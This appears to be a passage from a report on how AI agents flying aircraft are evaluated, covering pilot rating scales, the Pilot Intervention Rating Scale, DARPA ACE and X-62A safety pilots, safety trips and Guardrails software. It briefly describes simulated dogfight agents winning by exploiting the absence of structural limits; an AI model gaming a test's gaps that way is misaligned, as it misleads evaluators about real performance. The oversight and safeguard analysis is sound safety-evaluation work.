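In the second, the automation is working properly and the pilot takes control partway through the task. He then either finishes the task or hands control back to the automation. This shows whether a change of control in either direction upsets the aircraft.

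In the third, the automation fails and the pilot has to finish the task. It may fail passively, by ceasing to act, or actively, by commanding something wrong. The rating can depend heavily on how long the pilot waits before acting. Testers often use a minimum delay of one second. They allow longer if the pilot is also attending to something else, his hands are off the controls, or the failure causes no jolt or sound, and they may add time for him to work out what went wrong. On a 3-degree approach at 140 knots, an aircraft descends about 12 feet a second. A pilot who takes over after five seconds is about 50 feet lower than one who takes over after one, and the two could reasonably give the same failure very different ratings.

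The pilot forms each of these ratings while flying, so the Cooper-Harper scale keeps its usual meaning. But none of the ratings measures how well the automation itself flies. An AI agent that wandered around the approach path could still get a 2 in the second evaluation if the aircraft was easy to take over. Bailey and colleagues offer the scheme as advice based on experience with aircraft, not on an experiment.

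They also call for the operator to be able to see what the automation is doing and predict what it will do next. Apollo's engineers had found that more complicated guidance logic was harder to monitor and took crews longer to learn. Predictability is a difficult standard for an AI agent to meet when even its developers can't fully predict its behaviour.

The three evaluations would transfer to software agents fairly easily. An accountant could reconcile one set of accounts by hand, then take over a second that the agent had half finished and a third that it had spoiled. The effort of untangling the agent's work would be compensation in the rating scale's sense, and the accountant could rate it from experience.

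### Remotely piloted aircraft

A remote pilot who steers a drone can report how much he compensates, but he may be compensating for the radio link or the screen as well as the aircraft. Longeauay and Baughman (2015), in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, argue that such aircraft need Cooper-Harper evaluations whenever a pilot is in the control loop, but that testers need to adapt the approach because of system delays and differences in flight controls and autonomy.

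Zahed (2018), in *Evaluation of Pilot and Quadcopter Performance from Open Loop Mission Oriented Flight*, compared three levels of automation in one small drone. In the most automated mode, the drone held its position by GPS. The pilot controlled its angle in the middle mode and how fast it rotated in the manual mode. Seven pilots flew a set path through gates three times in each mode and rated the drone on a shortened Cooper-Harper scale. Novices strayed further from the path than experienced pilots, and errors grew as automation decreased.

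Zahed then built statistical models to infer a pilot's experience level and the drone's mode from the ratings and measurements such as path error. The models got both right for an eighth pilot. This is weak confirmation, because with two experience levels and three modes, a random guess would get both right one time in six.

In a later study, *Handling Qualities Assessment and Performance Evaluation for Unmanned Aerial Systems and Pilots*, Herrington, Zahed and Fields evaluated new drone pilots before, during and after an intensive training program. They combined Cooper-Harper ratings with measurements such as the time taken, and deliberately judged pilot and aircraft together. Judging them together makes sense for an organisation that will train its own crews, but if a drone's rating improves from 5 to 3 during the course, the improvement came from the pilot. Anyone comparing two AI agents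 by how well people work with them would have to make sure those people had similar training.

Many operators of unmanned vehicles don't steer. They set goals on a screen and watch the vehicle carry them out, so they have to compensate for the display's shortcomings. Donmez, Cummings and colleagues (2010), in *Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays*, rewrote the Cooper-Harper decision tree for these operators. The questions are whether the operator can complete the mission safely, whether the display helps, and whether it helps with changing the plan. Ratings range from 1, for a display that the operator doesn't have to compensate for, to 10, for one that lacks critical information.

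Sixty students each spent 15 minutes supervising either one simulated drone or four simulated ground robots, then used the scale to rate the display. Of the 57 who found faults, 86% said the scale had helped and 32% said they couldn't have found the faults without it. Students who made few or no mistakes with the display had about six times the odds of giving it a better rating (95% interval about 2 to 20). The ratings may have reflected real faults, but students who struggled may also have marked the display down out of frustration. Donmez and colleagues didn't compare the scale with other ways of finding faults, such as an expert review.

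Half of the students used a general version of the scale and half used one rewritten for their mission. Nine students with the rewritten version noticed that it was hard to send a ground robot to exactly the right place, and none with the general version did. An earlier paper, *Interpreted Cooper-Harper for Broader Use*, said that people frequently misused the original scale by applying it beyond its purpose, and recommended adapting it to each use. The students' results give that advice some support, though nine people looking at one display is not much evidence.

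### The Pilot Intervention Rating Scale

Robert Joslin, a former military and FAA test pilot who teaches at Embry-Riddle, proposed a different approach in Defense Acquisition Magazine in 2025. His Pilot Intervention Rating Scale (PIRS) grades the occasions when the pilot had to step in, rather than the pilot's workload. An intervention is an action that deals with a threat or an undesired aircraft state and preserves the aircraft's safety margins. The pilot may interrupt something the automation is doing or do something it has omitted.

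Joslin gives the Turing test as his theoretical basis. In that test, a person questions a human and a computer without seeing them, and the computer passes if the questioner can't tell which is which. The cockpit equivalent is presumably automation that flies so competently that the pilot never has a reason to take over. The analogy is loose, because a safety pilot knows that software is flying and has no human-flown aircraft to compare it with. The pilot might also take over because the software did something safe that no human would do. The layout of PIRS is based much more on the Cooper-Harper and Bedford scales.

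The evaluator starts at the lower left of the card. If the pilot intervened, the evaluator then decides whether the flight could continue using normal procedures. If it could, the intervention is Level 1. If it couldn't, the intervention is Level 2, or Level 3 if the aircraft or any person was in danger.

Each level has two scores. An action gets the odd score if the pilot followed an existing procedure, such as one in a pocket checklist or the flight manual, and the even score if the pilot used an ad hoc procedure, either new or adapted from an existing one.

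| Score | Level | Consequence the pilot avoided | Procedure he used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, normal | Inconvenience, with no effect on safety | Existing |
| 2 | 1, normal | Inconvenience, with no effect on safety | Ad hoc |
| 3 | 2, abnormal | Minor damage or minor injury | Existing |
| 4 | 2, abnormal | Minor damage or minor injury | Ad hoc |
| 5 | 3, emergency | Major aircraft damage, serious injury or death | Existing |
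| 6 | 3, emergency | Major aircraft damage, serious injury or death | Ad hoc |

The card also has space for a short note identifying the AI system and describing what the pilot did. Joslin defines an abnormal condition as one in which nobody's safety is in danger, yet the consequences listed for it include minor injury. This definition needs revision because two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a risk of minor injury to passengers belongs in Level 2 or Level 3.

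### Three scored interventions

In *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a 2026 talk to flight testers in Fort Worth, Joslin scored several real reports. One that received a 5 involved the flight director, an instrument that shows the pilot where to steer. It indicated that the aircraft was exactly on course, but the aircraft would have missed the runway if the pilot hadn't intervened.

The questions on the card don't obviously lead to that score. A small turn back towards the runway is a normal manoeuvre, and if the approach could then continue normally, the score would be 1. Joslin reached 5 by applying a separate rule that isn't on the card. It assigns the highest level to any intervention during take-off, departure, approach or landing, and to any that involves a possible collision or an unusual attitude. The rule is reasonable, since a small error near the ground can kill people, but a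 tester who had only the card might score the same event 1.

In another report, an aircraft reached 270 knots at 7,000 feet. The US speed limit below 10,000 feet is 250 knots, so the pilot had to slow down to avoid a violation. Joslin scored this 1. He gave a 3 to a similar report in which an aircraft, away from take-off and landing, would have "oversped" if the pilot had not intervened. He seems to have scored them differently because the second aircraft was approaching one of its own limits, though he said he would have to look up the conditions.

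An audience member asked whether the scale measured safety or acceptability, since breaking a speed limit in cruise isn't dangerous. Joslin answered that it covers both, and that context matters. If the speeding aircraft is catching up with another, a collision may be developing. By his rule, the same 270 knots could then score at least 5 because of traffic that the pilot's report may not mention.

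### The case for a simple scale

Joslin complains that existing safety systems mostly classify pilots' errors. If a pilot prevents an accident, the event may be recorded only in a free-text comment or told as a story at the bar, so nobody can count it. His best-known examples are the airliner that ditched in the Hudson River after hitting geese and the one that reached Sioux City after losing all its hydraulics. The crews had no explicit procedure for either emergency. Joslin doubts that an AI system would have handled them, because it could not have learned from earlier cases.

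He also argues in Defense Acquisition Magazine that new technology often waits a long time for certification because authorities have no standards for it, and that a clear process would shorten the negotiations. With a common score, authorities could compare flights, aircraft and programs. Engineers could use clusters of high scores to decide where to improve the software, where to fly more tests, and perhaps which jobs to leave to a human.

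For this purpose, Joslin wants the scale to be as simple as possible. A flight test engineer or another crew member who isn't flying can fill in the card soon after the event, and the crew can discuss it at the debriefing. Evaluators may give only whole numbers. People with limited expertise need to know only that high is bad and that a five always means the same thing.

The scale is useful for evaluating AI agents because someone who watched the flight can score it, since none of the questions is about effort. But two interventions can both get a 5 even if one pilot recovered easily and the other barely managed it. A team could distinguish these cases by having the pilot also give a Cooper-Harper rating for the takeover, as in NASA's second and third evaluations.

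### The trial on NASA's safety reports

Joslin couldn't get flight test reports because most are proprietary, so he tried the scale on incident reports that pilots and others had voluntarily submitted to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. A search for "automation", "intervention" and related words found 139 reports, dating from the 1980s to 2024.

Many of these hits did not involve a pilot correcting automation. Joslin excluded cases in which pilots fixed their own mistakes or each other's, refused a controller's instruction, or were corrected by a controller. According to the conference abstract, *Application of a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale to Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 35 reports remained, about a quarter of the hits. Joslin concluded that someone has to read each report in context, and he was wary of leaving that to a language model.

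The scores ran from 1 to 5. No report received a 6, the score for emergencies in which the pilot has to improvise, like the two Joslin used to justify the scale. The trial shows that he could fit 35 ordinary reports into the other categories, but it didn't test the scale on the events he most wanted to capture.

The talk and the abstract describe the results slightly differently. In the talk, Joslin described "kind of an even split" between emergency and normal interventions. In the abstract, the "preponderance" of interventions got high scores corresponding to an emergency. If both refer to the same 35 reports, and "preponderance" means a majority, at least 18 were emergencies. At least one was abnormal, because Joslin gave it a 3, so at most 16 were normal. A split of 18 to 16 would fit both descriptions, though "preponderance" would be a strong word for it. Joslin may also have changed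 some scores between the two accounts. His rule about take-off and landing can move a report from 1 to 5, so a small change in how he applied it would change the balance considerably.

He showed the breakdown on a slide without reading out the numbers, and the abstract doesn't give them either. Until he publishes the individual scores, it is safer to say that emergencies were common in the sample than that they made up most of it.

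Joslin acknowledges several other limits. Nobody verifies the reports, so he had to assume they were truthful, and the writers' biases and experience affect what they say. He calls for more rigorous research with a larger set of reports. None of the writers described the automation as AI, so the trial is evidence about older automation. He also declined to use a database of flight test accidents because many entries were too dated, although some of the reports he used were decades old.

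Even accurate scores would not show how often automation needs human intervention, because people choose which incidents to report and nobody knows how many uneventful flights there were for each of the 35 interventions. A test program could estimate the rate by recording its flight hours. Three scores of 5 would be alarming in ten hours of flight but might compare well with human pilots in 10,000 hours.

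### Whether two scorers would agree

Neither account of the trial mentions a second scorer or any measure of agreement. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because Joslin's case for comparing programs depends on different people giving the same event the same score. Test pilots can disagree widely even when they use the Cooper-Harper scale, which has a similar decision tree.

Evaluators may agree better on PIRS ratings, because they can mostly use records to check whether a checklist contained the right procedure, whereas they have to judge whether a workload was tolerable. But PIRS also requires them to judge whether anyone was in danger, and the rules that Joslin explained only in his talk could easily cause disagreement.

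The missing test would take little work, since a second pilot could score the same 35 reports without seeing Joslin's scores. If both scorers put 18 reports in Level 3, one in Level 2 and 16 in Level 1, they would agree on the level about 47% of the time by chance. Agreement on 80% of the reports would then give a kappa of about 0.62. The researchers should report agreement on the procedure separately, since the scorers might agree that an event was an emergency but disagree on whether the pilot improvised.

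### Severity and novelty in one number

PIRS ranks interventions first by severity, then by the pilot's procedure within each severity level. Each score stands for one combination of the two, so a 4 always means an abnormal condition and an ad hoc procedure. Averages are misleading, as they are with Cooper-Harper ratings. A program with one 1 and one 6 has the same average as a program with one 3 and one 4, but only the first came close to a disaster.

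Novelty also calls for a different response from severity. After a 5, engineers may be able to program the existing procedure into the software, but after a 6, someone first has to write a procedure or decide that the job still needs a human. Even a 2 can be valuable, because it reveals, before anyone is hurt, a situation nobody had planned for, and an engineer who looked only for high scores would miss it.

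The even scores also depend partly on the pilot. If a pilot forgets a step of the emergency checklist and improvises successfully, the event gets a 6, but if a colleague remembers the step, the same failure gets a 5. This may help in studying pilots' resilience, one of Joslin's aims, but it makes the score a less reliable measure of the automation. Reporting the level and the type of procedure in separate columns would avoid most of these problems and add almost no work.

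### What would have happened without the pilot

Scorers in the trial had to judge what the consequence would have been "had the pilot not intervened", which nobody could observe because the pilot did intervene. The automation might have corrected itself two seconds later. This is harder to judge when a cautious pilot takes over early, because scorers see less of how the situation was developing.

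In Defense Acquisition Magazine, Joslin says that evaluators must check whether each intervention was appropriate, since an unnecessary one can reduce safety. PIRS has no score for an unnecessary intervention, so evaluators have to check for these separately. Otherwise, a nervous safety pilot who intervenes without need could lower a good agent's rating.

One way to check whether a pilot needed to take over from the automation is to recreate the situation in a simulator and let the automation continue. The result depends on how accurate the simulator is. *Flight Test Evaluation of Automation-Induced Oscillations*, by Zahn, Patterson and colleagues, describes tests in 2022 and 2023 in which NASA software guided two Sikorsky helicopters with pilots on board. The software's commands sometimes made the helicopters oscillate. Simple simulations hadn't predicted this, but detailed ones that included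 the helicopter's flight dynamics did. An evaluator who replayed a takeover in the simple simulator might have wrongly concluded that it was unnecessary.

Checking whether an intervention was justified can be easier with software agents. If the evaluator saved the state of a test system just before a supervisor stepped in, the agent can continue from that point in a sealed copy. Because an agent's behavior varies from run to run, the evaluator should repeat this many times. If the agent deletes the wrong records in 14 of 20 continuations, the intervention was justified, and the evaluator has a rough estimate of the risk.

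### Harmful acts that nobody interrupts

The first question on the card is whether the pilot intervened. If he didn't, the chart lists the flight as normal, with no inconvenience or safety consequences. This assumption is dangerous because the pilot may have missed the fault or noticed it too late.

The helicopter tests show how much a record of interventions can miss. Zahn and colleagues searched the flight data for periods in which the helicopter alternated between running more than a second early and more than a second late, while its nose pitched up and down by more than 2 degrees and its target speed oscillated. They report 64 such events, although the sessions listed in their appendix add up to only 41, five of them in a simulator. The events lasted more than four minutes on average.

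In one, the oscillations grew until the nose swung between about 9 degrees down and 8 degrees up, and the pilots disengaged the automation and levelled the helicopter by hand. That takeover would have received a PIRS score, but an oscillation from the same kind of fault would not if the crew did not intervene. The recorded timing error also began to oscillate before the pilots could feel anything, so engineers watching the data could have been warned before the crew.

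The problem is worse for software agents, which often work with nobody watching. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong company, no one may be there to intervene, and without an intervention the error gets no PIRS score. An evaluator would have to search the logs for harmful acts, grade their severity whether or not anyone stopped them, and record the interventions separately.

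## How AI agents were flight-tested in DARPA ACE and the fighter programs after it

DARPA began Air Combat Evolution in 2019 to develop AI that pilots would trust in air combat. It planned to test the agents in simulation, then on small drones, and finally on full-size aircraft such as the F-16, but it skipped the drone stage because the Air Force had an aircraft that could carry unproven agents at little extra risk.

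### The AlphaDogfight simulations

Before any flying, DARPA held a competition called the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI agents could learn to dogfight, which means fighting at close range between aircraft within sight of each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), Lockheed Martin's paper on its entry, explains that the work started with dogfighting because pilots have to master its basic manoeuvres before they move on to missions such as escorting other aircraft or suppressing air defences.

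Eight teams entered the AlphaDogfight Trials, including a university research institute, small companies and Lockheed Martin. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and a set of increasingly skilled opponents. The easiest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed. "Rosie" made small changes of height and speed at set times. A scripted opponent recognised the state of the fight and picked a response, much as a novice pilot might. The hardest opponent had learned by fighting copies of itself. The teams' agents faced APL's opponents in November 2019 and January 2020, and each other in May 2020. The public final was in August 2020.

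APL tracked the skill of its own learning agents by how often they won and by Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Under the usual scaling, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three games in four. Nobody has to judge how well the agent flew, which avoids the disagreements that occur when pilots give ratings. But an agent's rating also rises when it wins by doing something that would be unacceptable in a real aircraft.

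The final gave some reason to worry about this. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland contractor, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. If the five fights are treated as independent, that result supports a win rate of at least 55% against this pilot, with 95% confidence. *GTRI's Lessons Learned 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials*, from a research institute that also competed, notes that the agent won by facing its opponents and shooting, a difficult tactic that fighter pilots don't typically use. The pilot also fought in a virtual reality headset, which fighter pilots don't usually train in.

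*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports a caveat from Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, DARPA's program manager for ACE. He said the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rules about how "not to break the airplane". Developers added the structural limits before the first flights. The early wins probably overstated how well these agents would have fought in a real F-16, because a simulated agent that can pull harder than the real wings would stand has an advantage it would lose in the air.

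### Twelve flights in December 2022

The live tests used the X-62A, the two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School had long flown as VISTA. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes the preparation from an Air Force test pilot's point of view. Each team ran its agent's software first with a simulated aircraft, then on real hardware with the flying still simulated, and finally in live flight. Learning to use the project's software often took months. One team from the Air Force and MIT flew a new kind of agent within six months, which was quick for ACE.

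The agents worked the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot would, but they didn't have to find their opponent. Search explains that they received the opponent's data directly, perhaps fewer than 100 numbers, whereas a real fighter's sensors can produce megabits of data a second, some of it wrong. The tests therefore covered how the agents flew and fought, but not how they would cope with a false radar contact or an infrared camera that loses its target against the sky.

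From December 1 to 16, 2022, the X-62A made 12 flights with AI agents. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the flights were split between ACE and AFRL's own program, whose agents fought a simulated opponent from beyond visual range. ACE's agents dogfought simulated aircraft flown by other AI agents. This was a sensible intermediate step, because the X-62A pulled real g and had to stay inside its airspace, but couldn't collide with its opponent.

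Two accounts differ on what the figure of 17 hours measures. According to 50skyshades' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power*, which reprints a Lockheed Martin announcement, an AI agent flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours. According to Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*, four developers' agents flew over a 17-hour period. The first version is more plausible, since DARPA reports that the flights took place over several days, and 17 hours divided among 12 flights is about 85 minutes each.

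DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL as the four developers. Each flight had numerous test points, with different starting positions, simulated opponents and simulated weapons. Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected but did not describe. The kind of difference matters to an engineer because a better model of the aircraft would fix, for example, a slower roll than the agent had learned to expect, but not a change in the agent's tactics.

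DARPA estimates that skipping the planned small-drone step and going straight to a full-size jet saved a year or more. Skipping a planned step would be a bad sign in ordinary envelope expansion, but the main advantage of small drones was presumably that a crash would be cheap and kill nobody, and the X-62A reduced the risk differently, by making a crash unlikely.

### The X-62A's safety system

Two pilots fly in the X-62A, and the safety pilots can disengage the AI independently (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Kohler writes that the lack of such independent control was one reason machine learning had historically been prohibited in aircraft.

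The aircraft also has automatic "safety trips", which monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, called the experience "disconcerting", because for a moment things still seem to be getting worse.

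The safety trips date from the late 1990s, and the school left them unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft's computers for AI. This was probably the most important decision in the program, because ACE's developers changed their agents constantly. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or about 4,800 lines per flight. In flutter testing, even a minor structural change can make earlier results unreliable, and a good flight by one version of an agent was similarly weak evidence about the next. But the trip system was the same on every flight, so the team could rely on decades of experience with it even when they knew little about the agent.

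This is why the agents could change quickly. AFRL says engineers switched from one program's agent to another's in minutes, and could update an agent with data from a flight and fly it again within hours, without new airworthiness problems. Hatch (2023), in *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA*, reports that the fastest updates took 14 hours. These times apply to an agent whose developers had already done the months of integration that Search describes.

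Gray told The Air Current that all of these tests were "low risk", meaning no riskier than normally flying an F-16, even though the pilots were handing the controls to "completely unproven robots". Col. James Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, made the same point in Prince's *The AI Test Force*, saying that the X-62A could carry very immature software that might perform poorly without really putting the crew at risk.

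Limits on the aircraft's own motion won't stop an agent from choosing a foolish tactic, and they wouldn't by themselves keep it from hitting another aircraft. An evaluator of software agents could copy the arrangement by keeping the same blocks and permissions while developers change the agent. Writing them would be harder than setting limits for an F-16, because engineers know fairly well which speeds and loads will damage the aircraft, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways an agent could damage a company's records.

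### Pressing against the limits on purpose

A safety trip ends the run, which protects the crew but loses the test point. Engineers from the company 3Laws and several universities tried a gentler method on the X-62A in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results in more technical detail than any ACE announcement, although a human pilot, rather than an AI agent, supplied the commands.

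Their software, called Guardrails, continually works out what would happen if the aircraft began an escape manoeuvre now. In these tests the escape was a level 180-degree turn. The software predicts the path of that turn and finds the smallest safety margin along it, *h*, which reaches zero when the escape would only just work. It then mixes the pilot's command with the escape command. The escape command gets a weight of

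λ = e^(−βh),

for any positive margin, and the pilot's command gets the rest. The constant β sets how late the software steps in. When βh is 3, the pilot's command has 95% of the weight, and at 0.7 the two commands have about half each. At zero the escape command has full control.

The team limited the load on the aircraft to between 0.2 and 4 g, set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700, and drew a boundary that the aircraft wasn't to cross. Over five flights, pilots deliberately tried to break these limits at 14 test points, first one limit at a time and later in combination. This tests a safeguard much better than waiting for an agent to misbehave, because the pilot can create the conditions where the safeguard might fail.

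Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but the measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. This happened because the software limited the command, which the real aircraft followed less closely than the simplified model did. The team could remove the overshoots by adding a margin. A test card with a set tolerance, such as 0.2 g, would have defined in advance whether such a run passed.

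The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the height limits, as control passed rapidly between him and the software. The team knew how to reduce this but preferred to leave the pilot more control. It had tuned the escape manoeuvre using pilots' comments on how the behaviour felt. It did not report any Cooper-Harper or pilot-induced oscillation ratings, though the oscillation scale would have suited this problem well.

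### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023, the X-62A's agents flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot for the first time. Valpiani told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the tests moved to live flight only after simulations showed that the agent was routinely safe. Students at the Test Pilot School had a large part in designing the tests.

The team had the agents fly defensively first, then gradually put them on the offensive, and finally had the two aircraft meet nose to nose. Neither DARPA nor the school has explained this order in detail, but it makes sense. When the agent is defending, the human attacker is behind it and can see what it does and break off if it does something odd. When the agent attacks, it controls more of the distance between them, and in a head-on pass neither side has much time to correct a mistake. Some fights started from even positions, and others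 started with one aircraft at a disadvantage.

The aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other. Kohler gives a speed of 1,200 miles per hour, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports Mach 2. Fighters can't turn tightly at Mach 2, so Kohler's figure is easier to believe, and it is probably the closing speed of two aircraft flying at about 600 mph each. At that rate they would close 2,000 feet in just over a second. Testers often allow a pilot at least one second to react when automation fails, so a safety pilot couldn't have been the main protection against a collision at the closest point. The team had to rely on what it had learned about the agent in the earlier steps, on the planned separation, and on the other pilot.

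Engineers changed the software throughout testing. Valpiani told Aerospace America that they often made changes overnight and loaded them while the X-62A was taxiing or already airborne. The team also swapped between agents from different developers, including one that APL supplied as a benchmark. Variable-stability aircraft were built for similar comparisons, except that engineers varied the aircraft's handling instead of the pilot.

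The school also checked whether the agents followed the same rules as human pilots. In *The AI Test Force*, Valpiani described this as the main focus of its work with DARPA, first in simulation and then in the air. This is a clearer standard than whether a pilot liked the flying, because whether an agent broke a minimum distance doesn't depend on who is watching. The school has not published how often the agents complied.

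Hefron flew in the aircraft and told Aerospace America that it "wasn't terribly different" from flying with a student, since an instructor doesn't always know what a student is thinking either. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall sat in the front seat while agents responded to a simulated threat. According to the U.S. Air Force's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. Neither Hefron nor Kendall based his impressions on a written standard that someone else could apply.

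### Have Remy and the unfamiliar turn

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train agents to evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents in simplified simulations and randomly varied the conditions. An agent that learns to cope with many slightly inaccurate simulations of an F-16 may also cope with the real aircraft. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators. In the last of these, the students sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in flight.

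At least five agents flew on the X-62A that autumn, over about half a dozen flights. The crew took off manually, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and started the run. The run ended when the agent dodged the simulated missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took back control. Each run had a set-up, a start and defined stopping conditions, which gave it much of the structure of a test card.

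Lockheed Martin counted more than 100 test points, according to The Aviationist, which would be about 17 per flight. The students also tried out software that monitors how closely an agent's flying matches its behaviour in simulation. This may be the most useful part of the project for envelope expansion, where testers decide whether to continue by comparing a measurement with a prediction. In its announcement, Lockheed Martin called the transfer from simulation to flight "robust" but gave no measure of it.

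The agents mostly evaded missiles in ways the pilots recognised, such as rolling upside down and pulling. But First Lt. James Wang, a flight test engineer on board, recalled that one agent turned left by rolling right and pushing, where a pilot would have rolled left and pulled. The crew floated up out of their seats in a wide outside turn that became a dive. Wang called one of his flights "extremely nauseating".

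It is hard to say whether that was a good manoeuvre. Pilots have strong reasons to avoid negative g, because people tolerate it badly, but those reasons don't apply to a drone. An expert who graded the turn on its resemblance to good piloting would mark it down, and might have done the same to the head-on shots that won the AlphaDogfight final, while one who graded the result would need to know whether the missile missed. A rating scale for flying agents would have to specify whether it measured resemblance to good piloting or the result, and whether the aircraft was meant to carry people.

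Participants told Aerospace America that they wanted to know whether the agents could move from simulation to flight, and all agreed that they could. Avoiding every missile wasn't the goal, since evasion was impossible in some scenarios. No success rate has been published, even for the scenarios in which evasion was possible.

### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

The X-62A's tests in April 2026 removed one of the simplifications that Search had criticised, because the agents had to act on live sensor data about a real aircraft. In the HAVE HEAT project, agents located their target with a Lockheed Martin infrared sensor and flew the X-62A to intercept it. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, and *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target as a T-38 training jet. The test's difficulty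 depends on how much the T-38 manoeuvred and how many attempts failed, but the Air Force's announcement includes neither detail.

The team flew HAVE HOLIDAYS in the same month. Kohler describes it in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* as a test of how well different developers' technology fits into the aircraft's computer. It included a third-party agent from outside the large defence contractors, and improved safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Ground testing for both projects took three months. The third-party agent may matter more than the intercepts for comparing agents, because testers can put agents from different developers through the same test points on a common aircraft with common limits.

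Demand for X-62A tests seems to be high. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports that the Air Force received more than 30 proposals for tests in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, though it had planned to choose three.

Because the X-62A is a single aircraft, DARPA and the Air Force have converted a group of ordinary F-16s under a program called VENOM, which began as part of ACE. DARPA (2026) announced on July 16 that an AI agent was controlling one of them in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot can flip a switch to change between human and AI control, and the conversion doesn't change the jet's core software. DARPA plans to use the fleet for its next program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which will test beyond-visual-range fights involving several aircraft.

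DARPA's announcement doesn't mention an automatic system like the X-62A's safety trips. If the VENOM aircraft have fewer automatic limits, the safety pilot would have to catch more problems, and Gray's argument that every test is low risk would need new support. Moving an agent from the X-62A to a VENOM aircraft would also change the safeguard, which had stayed the same until then.

### Which methods are in use

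The published figures are fairly detailed about how much flying the teams did, and nearly silent about how well the agents did it.

| Tests | Opponent | Published counts | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE and AFRL, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | 12 flights, over 17 hours | No major issues; unspecified differences from simulation |
| ACE, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | 21 ACE test flights in total | Wins and losses classified; no takeover by the pilots |
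| Have Remy, 2025 | Simulated missiles | About 6 flights, over 100 test points, at least 5 agents | Participants agreed that the agents coped with real flight |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | T-38 | 8 flights | 27 intercepts |
| VENOM, June and July 2026 | Not announced | Not announced | An agent controlled the aircraft |

The teams clearly used several of the flight testers' methods. They defined test points, raised the realism of their simulations in steps, moved from simulated opponents to real ones, set limits at which a run had to stop, and kept safety pilots on board throughout. They very likely also used test cards, hazard analyses and safety reviews, because the Test Pilot School belongs to the 412th Test Wing, whose handbook describes how to plan a test. But those documents aren't public, so outsiders can't check what the teams predicted before each step or what result would have made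 them stop.

No one appears to have published a structured rating of the agents themselves for any of these programs, such as a counterpart to the Cooper-Harper rating or grades from several pilots who watched the same run, or any figure for how well such pilots agreed. ACE did measure how much pilots trusted the AI, but that describes the pilots rather than the agents. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that during the flights before the dogfights, the crew switched between agents "to evaluate their performance", so they judged the agents in some way. They may have used an unstructured debriefing or a careful scale that remains classified.

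One practical reason for the gap is that the programs had other measures. A dogfight has a winner and a missile hits or misses, so evaluators needed expert opinion less than they did for handling qualities. But counting wins wouldn't be enough, because in some Have Remy scenarios even the best possible agent would be hit. If pilots had rated those runs against an agreed standard, they could have judged whether an agent was hit because it flew badly or because its position was hopeless.

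In a 2025 call for research partners, *Techniques and Frameworks for Testing AI Control of Aerospace Vehicles*, the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School refers to a "critical need" for better test methods because AI controllers don't always do the same thing twice. AFRL researcher Hobbs went further in Aviation Week's *Agility Matters* (2024). After witnessing an AI test flight on the X-62A, she concluded that nothing she knew about traditional verification would help the Air Force use the technology quickly.

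### What "no takeover was needed" shows

Officials have repeatedly said that the pilots never had to take control from the AI during ACE. This is the nearest thing to a published test result. It is probably true, because two people were on board each flight and engineers had the recordings, so colleagues could easily have exposed a false claim.

The test record covers few flights, though. The exact number is uncertain, because Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 before the dogfights began. If all 21 flights in Kohler's count passed without a takeover, and each was a fair sample of the same agent's flying, the team could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of such flights would need one. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 flights without a takeover. The 17 hours flown in December 2022 are also too few to rule out a true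 rate of about one takeover every six hours.

These calculations are generous because the agents changed between flights, and the tests ranged from flights against simulated opponents to head-on passes. The head-on passes with a crewed F-16 mattered most, but nobody has published how many there were.

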